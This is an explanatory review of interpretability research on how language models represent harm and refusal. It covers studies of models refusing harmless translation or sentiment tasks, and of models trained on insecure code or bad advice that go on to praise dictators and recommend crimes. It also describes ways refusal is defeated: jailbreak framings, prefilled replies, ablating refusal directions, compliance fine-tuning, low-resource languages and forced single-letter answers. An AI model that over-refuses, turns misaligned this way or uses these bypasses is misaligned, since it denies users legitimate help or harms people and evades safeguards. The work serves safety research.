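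Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports a refusal that the method could not explain. Haiku refused when a user asked how to make a bomb, spelling "bomb" with spaces between the letters. Features for harmful requests were active, but the researchers found none specific to making a bomb. With the same spelling, Haiku also refused to say how to detect a bomb. The inputs to the early harmful-request features were mostly error nodes. The researchers speculate that the spelling resembled attempts to get around safeguards that Haiku had learned to refuse, but they found no direct evidence of this.

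The same post shows that feature labels can mislead. One harmful-request feature appeared to be about making bombs in the published example texts. With more varied prompts, it responded as strongly to a question about what is in *The Anarchist Cookbook* as to one about how to make a bomb. A feature that looks specific may therefore be fairly general, which makes it harder to tell where several harms converge. The dictionary may also split one general concept into several features, so Lindsey and colleagues treat the amount of generalisation they find as a lower bound.

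### How far convergence supports compression

Convergence is the most direct evidence for the compression reading because tracing can show the separate inputs, the common feature and the causal connections between them. The other experiments mostly compare directions or measure effects on refusal. Tracing also avoids the problem of a shared harmless baseline.

But on the output reading we would also expect convergence at some point, because separate detectors would have to reach a common switch. The question is whether the harmful-request features represent a kind of situation or are already part of the decision to refuse. In Haiku they come before the refusal features, which favours the view that they represent a kind of situation. However, Lindsey and colleagues say the boundaries between these groups of features are fuzzy.

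If the general feature represents harm, it should do more than trigger refusals. The bleach experiment provides no evidence that it does, since Haiku could still warn about the danger when the researchers suppressed the feature. A version of Zhao and colleagues' inversion task could test whether activating the harmful-request features makes Haiku judge a harmless request dangerous. If it did, the features would do more than trigger refusals.

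Convergence also doesn't mean that the model loses the details. Components add to the residual stream, so a general feature can appear alongside the specific ones. Suppose that weapons and fraud have their own axes and that a later layer adds 5 on a third axis for either of them:

weapons: (1, 0, 0) → (1, 0, 5)
fraud: (0, 1, 0) → (0, 1, 5)

The cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.96, and the effective rank at 95% falls from 2 to 1, but the distance between the two points hasn't changed, and a probe can still tell them apart perfectly. Later layers that read only the third axis will treat weapons and fraud alike, while other layers can still use the difference. A low effective rank therefore can't show whether detail has disappeared or one component has become much larger than the rest, and in the bleach example, at least, the detail was still there.

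### A harmfulness axis chosen by design

In some work, harmfulness has a single dimension only because the researchers chose to represent it that way. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) describes a defence against attacks in which someone writes the beginning of the model's reply to make the model continue with harmful content. The defence measures harmfulness and refusal in the activations just before the reply, and restores the refusal signal if it later fades.

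To find the axes, the researchers start with words such as "illegal", "dangerous" and "malicious" for harmfulness, and "sorry" and "cannot" for refusal. They estimate which direction in each layer makes each word more likely, and apply a singular value decomposition to each set of directions. They always keep one axis for harmfulness, but for refusal they keep as many axes as the effective rank at 90%.

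The defence reduced harmful continuations of short forced openings to at most 3.8% in the three models of the main comparison. The harmfulness axis only helps determine when to intervene and how strongly, while the corrections follow the refusal axes, so this result doesn't show that harmfulness has one dimension. Keeping more harmfulness axes wouldn't show whether it does, since their number would depend on how similarly the model represents words like "illegal" and "malicious", not on whether it represents fraud and weapons as the same kind of thing.

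## What safety training changes inside the model

Developers train a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, a base model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Fine-tuning, which is further training on far fewer examples, then teaches the model to answer users and refuse some requests. If chat models have a general category of harm, safety training may have created it, or it may have formed during pretraining and safety training only linked it to refusal. Lindsey and colleagues proposed an intermediate explanation for Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which safety training connects dangers the model already represented to a general harmful-request feature.

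Safety training is more likely to cover harms that nobody foresaw if the category already exists before it starts.

### Base models that already refuse

Language models can refuse harmful requests before any fine-tuning, although researchers commonly assumed that they learn to refuse only during it. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, compared three base models with their chat versions. On average, the base models refused 48% of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, and the chat models refused 90%. Both kinds of model refused only 3% of harmless requests.

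Kissane and colleagues then used 32 pairs of harmful and harmless requests to compute one difference-in-means direction in each base model and another in its chat version, and applied both to the base model. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, adding the chat model's direction made the base model refuse even harmless requests, and ablating it almost completely stopped refusals. They conclude that fine-tuning strengthened a mechanism these two base models already had.

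LLaMA 1 7B behaved differently. Its base version also refused about half of the harmful requests, but ablation did not stop it from refusing. In its chat version, Vicuna 7B, ablating the chat model's own direction stopped the refusals, but ablating the base model's direction did not. Vicuna refused with long moral explanations, while the base model refused bluntly and, when steered with its own direction, often said it didn't understand or couldn't help. Fine-tuning seems to have given this model a partly new way of refusing.

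One possible reason is the age of the training data. LLaMA 1's data predates the release of ChatGPT, whereas the other two models may have learned from ChatGPT refusals that people had posted online. Commenters on the post added that, according to its technical report, Qwen2, the next generation of Qwen, was pretrained on data that included instruction examples and text written by earlier Qwen models. If the same is true of Qwen 1.5, its base version already had some chat training, and the transfer between versions is weak evidence about what a model learns from ordinary text. In a further test reported under the post, Pythia 12B, whose pretraining data is public, refused 13% of harmful requests.

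A base model can also refuse because refusing is a likely continuation. The prompts labelled the speaker as an assistant, and assistants in ordinary text turn down criminal requests. One commenter suggested that the same model would predict fewer refusals if the speaker were labelled a "henchman". To make such predictions, the model has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and the gap between 48% and 3% shows that it can, at least when their wording differs. So some of the link between harm and refusal exists before safety training. It is not yet known whether the model makes that link through one category of harm or many separate associations.

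### A change with one dominant direction

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, measured the change that safety fine-tuning makes. They ran the same prompts through a model before and after fine-tuning and recorded the activations x and x′ in each layer, at the position of the first token of the reply. They then looked for the matrix W and constant vector b that best predict the new activation from the old one:

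x′ ≈ Wx + b

If fine-tuning changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I. The difference W − I describes how the change depends on the original activation. Its singular values show how many dimensions the change involves, and its singular vectors show which directions.

For example, suppose that an activation has two coordinates, h for harm and r for refusal, and that fine-tuning makes the model add 2h to the second:

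(h, r) → (h, r + 2h)

The first row of W − I is then (0, 0) and the second is (2, 0). The matrix has one nonzero singular value, so its effective rank is 1. Pan and colleagues study the right singular vectors, which are the directions in the old activation that determine the change. In the example, that direction is (1, 0), the harm axis, although the change happens along the refusal axis.

The method may find a direction that the model already represented and that training only put to use. It can also miss existing features because, as Pan and colleagues note, a model that could already recognise toxic content might not need to change how it does so. We would therefore expect a low-rank change if safety training attached a response to an existing category, but finding such a change doesn't show that the category existed beforehand.

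The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was already a chat model, on 1,300 harmful and 1,300 harmless prompts. Many of the harmful prompts contained jailbreak wording. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce a given output, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which gives it two replies to each prompt and makes the preferred one more likely. After training, the average harmfulness score of replies to jailbreak prompts fell from 0.65 to 0.05.

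With supervised fine-tuning, the effective rank of the change was 1 in the first 10 of the model's 32 layers, regardless of what share of the total the researchers required. The rank peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 at the last layer. With DPO, the rank kept rising through the last layer.

A difference in outputs would easily explain the contrast at the last layer. According to the paper's appendix, the supervised version only had to label a prompt as safe or unsafe, while DPO trained the model on full replies. Pan and colleagues also attribute the contrast to more diverse outputs. The exact ranks are uncertain, however. Each activation has 4,096 dimensions, so if each of the 2,600 prompts supplied one activation, many different matrices would fit the data equally well.

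### Smaller directions for the framing of a request

In the later layers, the direction with the largest singular value predicted refusals about as well as an ordinary refusal direction. When the researchers removed the dominant direction of layer 25, the fine-tuned model lost its ability to refuse.

To interpret the smaller directions, the researchers traced each one back to the words of the prompt that contributed most to it. They also estimated how much each direction contributed to the dominant direction in layer 25. These are some of the results for layer 14, with words from an illustrative prompt they wrote.

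| Direction in layer 14 | Words that contributed most | Contribution to the dominant direction in layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | "divisive", "ideologies" | 0.517 |
| Second | "Imagine", "fictional", "hypothetical" | −0.108 |
| Fifth | parts of "ChatGPT" | 0.094 |
| Sixth | "happy", "help", "Imagine" | 0.086 |

The largest direction responds to a prompt's harmful subject, and the others respond to how the prompt presents it. Pan and colleagues interpret the second as hypothetical framing. The fifth responds to mentions of ChatGPT, which they interpret as a sign of role-play because many role-play prompts include the name. The sixth responds to an imaginary scenario combined with instructions to begin the reply cheerfully.

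Removing the sixth direction made the model stop refusing prompts of that one type, but it still refused the others. Its predictions of ordinary text became only slightly worse, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the change.

The researchers also suppressed most of the smaller directions together, except those that correlated strongly with harmfulness. Refusals fell again, even though the activations for harmful prompts moved away from those for harmless prompts along the dominant direction. The model may have answered because these activations were unlike anything in its training.

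This looks like several detectors connected to a common switch, as in the output reading, but they detect how a request is framed rather than what kind of harm it involves. The choice of model and data could explain this. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had already learned to refuse many plainly harmful requests, so fine-tuning mostly had to teach it to recognize disguised ones. If the model had learned harm as a category in earlier training, fine-tuning would have changed that category little. We would learn more by applying the same analysis to a base model's first safety training.

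The sixth direction still suggests that refusal may generalise poorly. The model learned to refuse one type of prompt partly by recognising its stock phrases, so it might not refuse the same request worded differently. Pan and colleagues suspect that models often learn such accidental cues during safety training.

### Training a model to comply

If safety training attaches a response to a representation of harm, further training should be able to detach the response and leave the representation in place. Zhao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a model on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant replies. The model began to answer other harmful requests too, but its harmfulness score for them hardly changed, even after training on 400 examples.

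The refusal direction also remained after fine-tuning. The researchers compared activations at the last template token for harmful requests that the model now answered and for harmless ones. The difference between the two averages was still a refusal direction, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. This effect was slightly weaker after training on more examples. Since the model answered both groups, the difference suggests that activations at that token record more than the decision to answer or refuse.

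A weakened refusal signal could explain this. Suppose the model refuses when the signal exceeds 1, and fine-tuning lowers it from 2 to 0.8 for harmful requests while it stays at 0 for harmless ones. The model now answers both kinds of request, but the signal still differs between them, and raising it above 1 still causes a refusal.

The experiment shows that a model can change its response to harm without much change in the harmfulness score, but it is weaker evidence that the model's judgement of harm stayed the same. Mishra and colleagues found that the score partly reflects wording that usually goes with harm, and training on compliant replies is unlikely to change how a model represents wording. The inversion task would be a better test because it would show whether the fine-tuned model still answers that the requests it complies with could cause harm.

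### Narrow training that changes unrelated behaviour

Some fine-tuning affects much more than refusals. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. As Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and have since produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports.

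This is relevant to compression because the behaviour that changes isn't refusal. A simple refuse-or-comply output can't explain why training on bad medical advice should affect answers about money. A representation that several topics share could explain it. A 2025 study by Soligo and colleagues seemed to find one, since models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets had very similar misalignment directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. (A misalignment direction is the difference in means between a model's misaligned and aligned answers.)

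In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) also looked for shared components. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen 2.5 3B on the medical, financial and sports data. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention step) by how far each head moved activations towards that copy's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Even one shared head would almost never occur by chance, but some heads may have a large influence whatever the training data.

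The researchers then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

These rates come from only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. All three datasets also consist of advice, which turns out to matter.

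Nadaf tested whether the shared representation exists before the harmful fine-tuning. An unaltered Qwen 2.5 14B chat model was given the same answer twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as cautious. Only the description changed, so the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. In each of four domains, including code and sports, Nadaf kept the four main axes of these differences. The resulting subspaces overlapped by an average of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

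Removing the shared subspace from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace made no difference. Adding the shared subspace to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers without any harmful training. This is good evidence that the subspace can cause misbehaviour. The prevention result is less informative, because the model also failed to learn to give the bad advice in the training data, so it may have had no narrow behaviour to generalise.

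Nadaf's experiment also can't show which stage of training formed the subspace, because the unaltered model had already gone through chat training. The subspace represents the character of the speaker, not the harmfulness of a request. The experiment supports the general idea that a model can act on an abstract category across many topics, but this category may not be the one that governs refusals.

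Zhao and colleagues suggest that because refusal directions are so similar across kinds of harm, fine-tuning that weakens refusal in one area could weaken it everywhere. That would explain why a model starts to comply with other dangerous requests, but not why it gives harmful advice in reply to an innocent question.

### Evidence against a single misalignment direction

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) present the strongest evidence against one shared direction. They suspected that earlier datasets gave similar directions because most had the same format, in which a user asks for advice and an assistant gives it. So they added insecure code and rewrote other datasets as code without changing the content. The table shows the average cosine similarity between misalignment directions from models trained on different data.

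| Training data compared | Model | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice and unpopular tastes | Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.80 |
| Medical advice and financial advice | OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.77 |
| Medical advice and the same advice as code | Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.46 |
| Financial advice and insecure code | OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.18 |
| Medical advice and insecure code | OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.04 |
| Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | Qwen 2.5 32B | −0.12 |

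The first row counts as strongly as the last against interpreting these directions as harm. The direction from unpopular tastes closely resembles the one from dangerous medical advice, even though those tastes include a harmless fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The second and third rows show how much format matters, since the direction from medical advice is more similar to the one from financial advice than to the one from the same medical advice written as code.

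Ablation gave a similar result. OLMo 3.1 32B, fine-tuned on bad medical advice, gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own misalignment direction lowered this rate to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. If the two directions represented the same thing, both ablations should have reduced misalignment. The increase is hard to explain, since removing an unrelated direction should have had very little effect. The result comes from one pair of models and one layer, and ablating random directions would show whether the increase is specific to the insecure-code direction.

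Li and colleagues propose that misalignment spreads from the training data to prompts that the model represents similarly. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the activations for 822 test prompts were from the average activation for the training data. Prompts further away drew less harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They chose the layer with the strongest correlation and averaged prompts in groups of up to 20, both of which make the relationship look stronger than it is for single prompts. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also reports that activations from before narrow fine-tuning, including those of the pretrained model, could predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards.

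Models that the researchers simply instructed to be evil showed no consistent relationship with distance. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning doesn't switch the model to a general evil persona. If it did, harm should appear about equally wherever a harmful answer was possible.

These results are compatible with Nadaf's, because a model can have a shared representation of reckless speakers that some training data activates more than other data does. Nadaf found that code shared in the subspace before fine-tuning, whereas Li and colleagues measured the effects of fine-tuning on code-format data. But similarity alone might also explain the spread. Training on medical advice could then change a model's financial advice because the model represents the two kinds of question similarly, even if it doesn't place both in a category of harm.

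## Recognised harm without refusal, and refusal without harm

If a model acts on a general category of harm, it should refuse harmful requests that differ from those in its safety training. Requests in other languages can test this, because developers centre safety training on English. If a model represents a request in Amharic as harmful but answers it anyway, its category of harm covers the request but does not trigger a refusal. Refusals of harmless tasks can show whether refusal depends on anything besides harm.

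### One refusal direction for many languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated Arditi and colleagues' prompts into 13 languages with Google Translate. They computed a refusal direction in one language and ablated it while the model responded to harmful requests in the others. Ablating the English direction greatly increased compliance in every language where the model normally refused. Ablating directions from German, Chinese and Thai did the same in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with compliance usually near or above 90%. The directions from different languages were roughly parallel.

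A refusal direction shared across languages counts against the narrowest account of its effect on output, that it only makes one opening word more likely. Refusals open with different words in different languages, and Wang and colleagues had to compile a separate list of openings for each. But declining is the same act in Thai and German, so a shared direction for it doesn't show that the model recognises harm in the same way in both.

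Yoruba was the exception. Without intervention, the three models answered between 57% and 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with at most 10% in English. Adding the English direction to Gemma reduced compliance to 0% in most languages, but only to 28% in Yoruba.

The researchers blame weak separation between harmful and harmless prompts in languages other than English. They measured it with the silhouette score, which compares an activation's average distance to its own group, a, with its average distance to the other group, b:

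s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score is near 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. It doesn't explain the failures well. In Llama 3.1 8B, Yoruba scored 0.32 and German 0.22, yet the model answered 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

The score can also be low when a linear probe could separate the groups perfectly. Suppose two requests in the same group are typically 10 apart because they concern different topics, and harmful requests are shifted by 2 along an axis on which nothing else varies. Two requests from different groups are then typically √(10² + 2²), or about 10.2, apart, and the score is about 0.02.

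In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 14B with three more languages that have little training text.

| Language | Harmful requests answered | English direction ablated | English direction added | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5% | 100% | – | 0.36 |
| Belarusian | 25% | 100% | 1% | 0.17 |
| Bashkir | 88% | 98% | 41% | 0.05 |
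| Tajik | 92% | 99% | 43% | 0.07 |

The English direction had some effect in every language tested, but adding it did not make the model refuse reliably in Bashkir or Tajik. A direction computed from Belarusian prompts worked nearly as well as the English one in most cases. Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik prompts did not work even in their own languages. Ablating the Bashkir direction lowered compliance in Bashkir from 88% to 72% instead of raising it.

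That failure doesn't show that the model has a separate refusal mechanism for Bashkir. Difference-in-means needs both requests that the model is about to refuse and requests that it is about to answer, and the model hardly refuses anything in Bashkir. The choice of layer also matters. The Bashkir and English directions were almost perpendicular at layer 30, where Ivanova extracted them, but were more similar around layers 35 to 40.

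### Harm signals in low-resource languages

When a model answers a harmful request in Amharic, it may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised the harm but failed to refuse. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tried to find out which. They extended the translated prompts to 23 languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts in each, and grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The table shows how often each model refused.

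| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, medium | Harmful, low | Harmless, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

The researchers computed a harmfulness direction for each language, and another from the pooled activations of the ten high-resource languages. Ablating the pooled direction at one middle layer nearly eliminated Qwen's refusals in the high-resource languages and reduced the other two models' refusal rates to below 15%. The researchers then projected prompts in the remaining languages onto the pooled direction.

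The projections still separated harmful from harmless prompts. On the scale from 0.5 to 1, the score was above 0.85 in most languages and far above guessing even in the weakest cases. For comparison, suppose the projection recorded only whether the model was going to refuse. With Qwen's average rates in low-resource languages, the score would be

0.5 + (0.288 − 0.135) / 2 ≈ 0.58

The activations therefore seem to distinguish harmful from harmless requests considerably better than the replies do.

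Harmful prompts in low-resource languages still had higher projections than harmless ones, but lower projections than harmful prompts in English or German, so fewer of them reached the range where the models refuse. Adding the pooled direction restored many refusals, though the low-resource languages required a larger addition. Aziz and colleagues conclude that these models often represent harm in low-resource languages without refusing.

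"Harmfulness direction" may be too strong a name here, because the researchers took activations from the final token, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations mainly follow refusal. The projection could therefore be a refusal signal too weak to stop the model from answering. Even so, the signal is stronger for harmful requests, so the model must have picked up some difference between harmful and harmless requests in a language where it rarely refuses.

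A second problem is that the judge model had instructions to count garbled and irrelevant replies as non-refusals, so some of the failures to refuse may come from a model that didn't understand the request. On a four-option test of general knowledge, Qwen scored between 26% and 28% in the four low-resource languages with results, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so it may understand almost nothing in these languages. But a poor result on this test doesn't mean that a model can't recognise harm. Gemma scored only 29% in Swahili, yet it refused 86% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones.

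The researchers also used the signal to correct refusals. They trained a small classifier on ten directions from the high-resource languages and set its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. If the classifier labelled a request as harmful, they added the pooled direction; otherwise, they ablated it. Refusals of harmful requests in the low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless ones from 9.9% to 12.7%. Without examples in the target language, the method still helped Qwen and Gemma but made Llama less selective.

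A low harm score explains only some of the harmful requests that the models still didn't refuse with the direction added. The classifier had missed 94% of these requests in Gemma, but it had flagged 68% of them in Qwen. Llama's were split about evenly between missed and flagged. The clearest case is Qwen in Amharic, where the classifier flagged 84% of harmful requests, yet 52% of all harmful requests were flagged and still not refused.

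The models represent harmfulness even in languages where they seldom refuse, which seriously limits what a general harm category can do for safety training. A developer could find the category in a model's activations and still be wrong to expect safe behaviour. Refusal apparently needs its own training coverage across languages, or at least a threshold suited to each language.

### Weak harm signals and weak refusal signals

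Other evidence suggests that both stages weaken together. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and the multilingual Aya Expanse 8B in 18 languages. Each of its 385 harmful prompts has a harmless partner with the same structure and length, such as a letter encouraging peace instead of violence. This removes much of the difference in wording that complicates comparisons between AdvBench and Alpaca.

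They sorted failures into three types:

- upstream, where the harm signal is too weak to trigger refusal;
- downstream, where the harm signal is present but something suppresses the refusal signal;
- mixed, where both signals are weak.

Mixed failures were the most common type in all three models. The few upstream failures were all in the group of languages with the least training data, which includes Yoruba, Zulu and Guaraní. There were no downstream failures. These labels apply to a language at a particular layer, not to individual requests, so we can't infer from them what share of harmful answers had each cause.

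This conflicts less than it first appears with the account of Aziz and colleagues, who attribute the failures to action. Both groups found languages in which the harm signal is readable but the refusal signal is too weak. They mainly disagree about what to call a harm signal that is weaker than in English but still usable. They also disagree on substance, about what happens when the signal is strong enough. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the refusal mechanism is intact and only lacks input, but Qwen often failed to refuse in low-resource languages even after Aziz and colleagues supplied more input.

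The two studies also differ on Yoruba. Ifebi and colleagues trained probes within each language. The probes scored at least 0.85 in the three better-resourced groups, but fell close to chance in the late layers for Yoruba and Zulu. Aziz and colleagues detected the harm signal in Yoruba well above chance, but they used a middle layer and compared harmful prompts with unrelated Alpaca instructions. Part of the signal they detected may reflect differences in topic or sentence form, which the matched pairs remove.

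The geometry also varied with the language. The smallest angle between the English harmfulness subspace and that of another language was 40 to 65 degrees for high-resource languages and 85 to 90 degrees for the lowest-resource group. The larger angles are weak evidence for languages like Yoruba, where the late-layer probes barely worked, because a probe that has learned mostly noise will be nearly perpendicular to the English directions in any case.

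The researchers also looked for a multilingual version of the refusal cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found in English. They fitted five perpendicular directions and measured the margin for each, meaning how much further harmful prompts project along it than harmless ones. In Qwen, the first direction had a margin of 9.7 in English and an average of 5.3 in other languages. The other four had margins near or below zero outside English, even though the fitting rewarded directions that worked across languages. The additional dimensions of the English cone may therefore depend on features of English prompts. However, the researchers fitted these directions to stored activations and did not test whether ablating them changes the model's behaviour.

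### Whether a translated request is a new situation

These results are relevant to compression only if a request in Amharic is new to the model in the right way.

Amharic differs from English in its surface form, including its script, so a classifier that counts English words would be useless on it. The probes for 55 kinds of harm did poorly on unfamiliar data partly because they relied on particular words. A harm signal that transfers between scripts can't depend on words in that way, so it must reflect something about meaning or the type of instruction.

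Translating a harmful request doesn't create a new kind of harm, and safety training probably included many similar requests in English. Suppose a model has separate detectors for malware and fraud, each relying on a concept that the model represents the same way in every language. Both detectors would then work in Amharic even if the model had no shared category of harm. Transfer across languages is therefore evidence that a representation generalises across languages, but much weaker evidence that it generalises across kinds of harm.

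Machine translation can also change the request. Aziz and colleagues translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. Average similarity for harmful prompts in low-resource languages was between 88 and 94 out of 100. Back-translation doesn't establish whether the translation sounds natural or whether speakers of the language would consider it equally harmful. Ivanova raises the same concern and could check the translations only by relying on related languages such as Russian, Turkish and Farsi.

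Aziz and colleagues ran a more convincing test, using harms that people wrote about in their own setting. The dataset, IndoSafety, is in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau, and includes risks specific to Indonesia, such as religious tensions, regional separatism and supernatural claims.

| Model | Refused, translated harms in low-resource languages | Refused, IndoSafety | Refused, IndoSafety with the classifier and steering |
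|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28.8% | 6.0% | 68.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.3% | 14.9% | 88.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5% | 16.2% | 60.4% |

All three models refused these prompts even less often than harmful prompts translated into the lowest-resource languages, so the type of request evidently matters as well as the language. Some of the low refusal rates may be reasonable, since the collection also covers milder problems such as relying too much on a chatbot.

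The classifier missed only 2% to 3% of the prompts about regional sensitivities. IndoSafety has no matching harmless prompts, so the researchers used translated Alpaca instructions instead, and a classifier that flagged every mention of religion or separatism would do just as well. The result is therefore only limited evidence that the harm signal covers local harms the developers are unlikely to have trained on.

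### Refusals of harmless tasks

If over-refusal happens because the model's category of harm is too broad, its activations for wrongly refused requests should resemble those for harmful requests.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) studies Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. It defines over-refusal as declining a harmless task because of the text the model has to work on, such as refusing to say whether the sentence "How to kill a person?" is positive or negative. The paper counts such a refusal as a mistake even when the text itself is dangerous, which is debatable for translation, since translating harmful instructions still produces harmful instructions.

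Ablating one refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, and the model still answered ordinary requests. At layer 12, activations clustered mainly by task, and each wrongly refused prompt lay among the answered prompts for the same task, not in a group near the harmful prompts. The silhouette score was 0.45 for tasks, but never above 0.17 for refused versus answered prompts within a task.

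This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmless requests refused by Llama 2 had low harmfulness scores, but it is weaker evidence than it appears because distances between whole activations mostly reflect the task. A wrongly refused translation request can be close to other translation requests overall and still project far enough onto the refusal direction to trigger refusal.

Maskey and colleagues also tested whether over-refusals have a common direction of their own. For each task, they subtracted the average representation of answered prompts from that of refused ones, then measured how well a single axis captured the resulting directions. They did the same for refusals of harmful requests.

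| Model | Over-refusal directions on one axis | Harmful-refusal directions on one axis |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9% | 79.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 67.3% | 73.5% |

Over-refusal needs more dimensions in all three models, but the difference is large only in Llama. In Gemma, the average over-refusal direction has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the harmful-refusal direction, so the two kinds of refusal are hard to tell apart. In Llama, the similarity is 0.41 at layer 17 in the first set of tasks and 0.67 in a larger set.

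Noise could account for some of Llama's extra dimensions. The first set contained 48 over-refusals, all from two tasks. In the larger set of 12 tasks, only one task had more than 18 over-refusals. The refused and answered averages are also close together within each task, so a given sampling error changes the direction between them more than it would if they were far apart. The estimated directions would therefore vary between tasks even if the underlying direction were the same.

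Interventions give a more practical comparison. The researchers ablated the general refusal direction, and separately used a method that steers differently for each task.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Before | General direction ablated | Task-specific steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks refused | 55% | 25% | 0% |
| Harmful requests refused | 65% | 20% | 30% |

Ablating the general direction more than halved over-refusals, so they depend on it considerably. Task-specific steering eliminated over-refusals and preserved somewhat more of the correct refusals than ablation did. But it still cut correct refusals from 65% to 30%, so it did not isolate a mechanism specific to over-refusal.

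The researchers also replaced individual attention heads' outputs on refused prompts with their outputs on answered prompts. Even the most effective heads changed only 3 of 49 over-refusals into answers. Llama's mistaken refusals seem to arise from many small contributions that vary with the task and partly reach the same refusal direction. This resembles several inputs feeding a common output more than a single harm category with a misplaced boundary, but the results from Qwen and Gemma support this interpretation much less.

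### When the answer has to be a letter

The required answer format can also affect whether a model refuses a harmful question. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B on a benchmark of questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Both models refused some of the questions in open-ended form, but almost never refused the same questions in multiple-choice form, where the instructions required a single letter. The change was due more to the single-letter requirement than to the presence of answer options.

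The models' knowledge didn't explain which questions they refused. In multiple-choice form, they answered correctly about as often on questions they refused in open-ended form as on questions they never refused.

In Llama, the refusal direction was much less active in the multiple-choice version. The table shows the cosine similarity between layer 11 activations and that direction.

| Prompts | Cosine with the refusal direction |
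|---|---|
| Clearly harmful requests, for reference | 0.34 |
| Open-ended questions that Llama usually refused | 0.11–0.12 |
| The same questions in multiple-choice form | about 0.035 |
| Harmless prompts | 0.03 |

Requiring a letter therefore kept the refusal signal itself close to its level on harmless prompts, as well as preventing the model from writing "I cannot". This held at a layer well before the one where the correct letter became likely. The effect was weak in Qwen, which had refused few of the questions and whose similarities were all near zero.

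Epifantsev and colleagues suggest that choosing a letter competes with refusing. To test this, they ablated ten attention heads in Llama that promote the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of "I", which opens nearly all of Llama's refusals, rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating random heads from the same layers had little effect. The result is evidence of some competition, but the model still strongly preferred to answer, and the same ablation did not bring back refusals in Qwen.

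Both versions have the same hazardous subject, so the category of harm can't determine refusal by itself. The signal must also depend on the kind of reply the model is preparing, which favours the output reading of the refusal direction. A multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge is therefore weak evidence of whether a model would refuse to share that knowledge in conversation.

The researchers measured only the refusal direction, so the experiment does not show whether the model still represents the question as harmful. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness score could help settle this if the letter instruction came before the question. A lower score would then suggest that the expected form of the answer changes both how the model represents the harm and how it responds.
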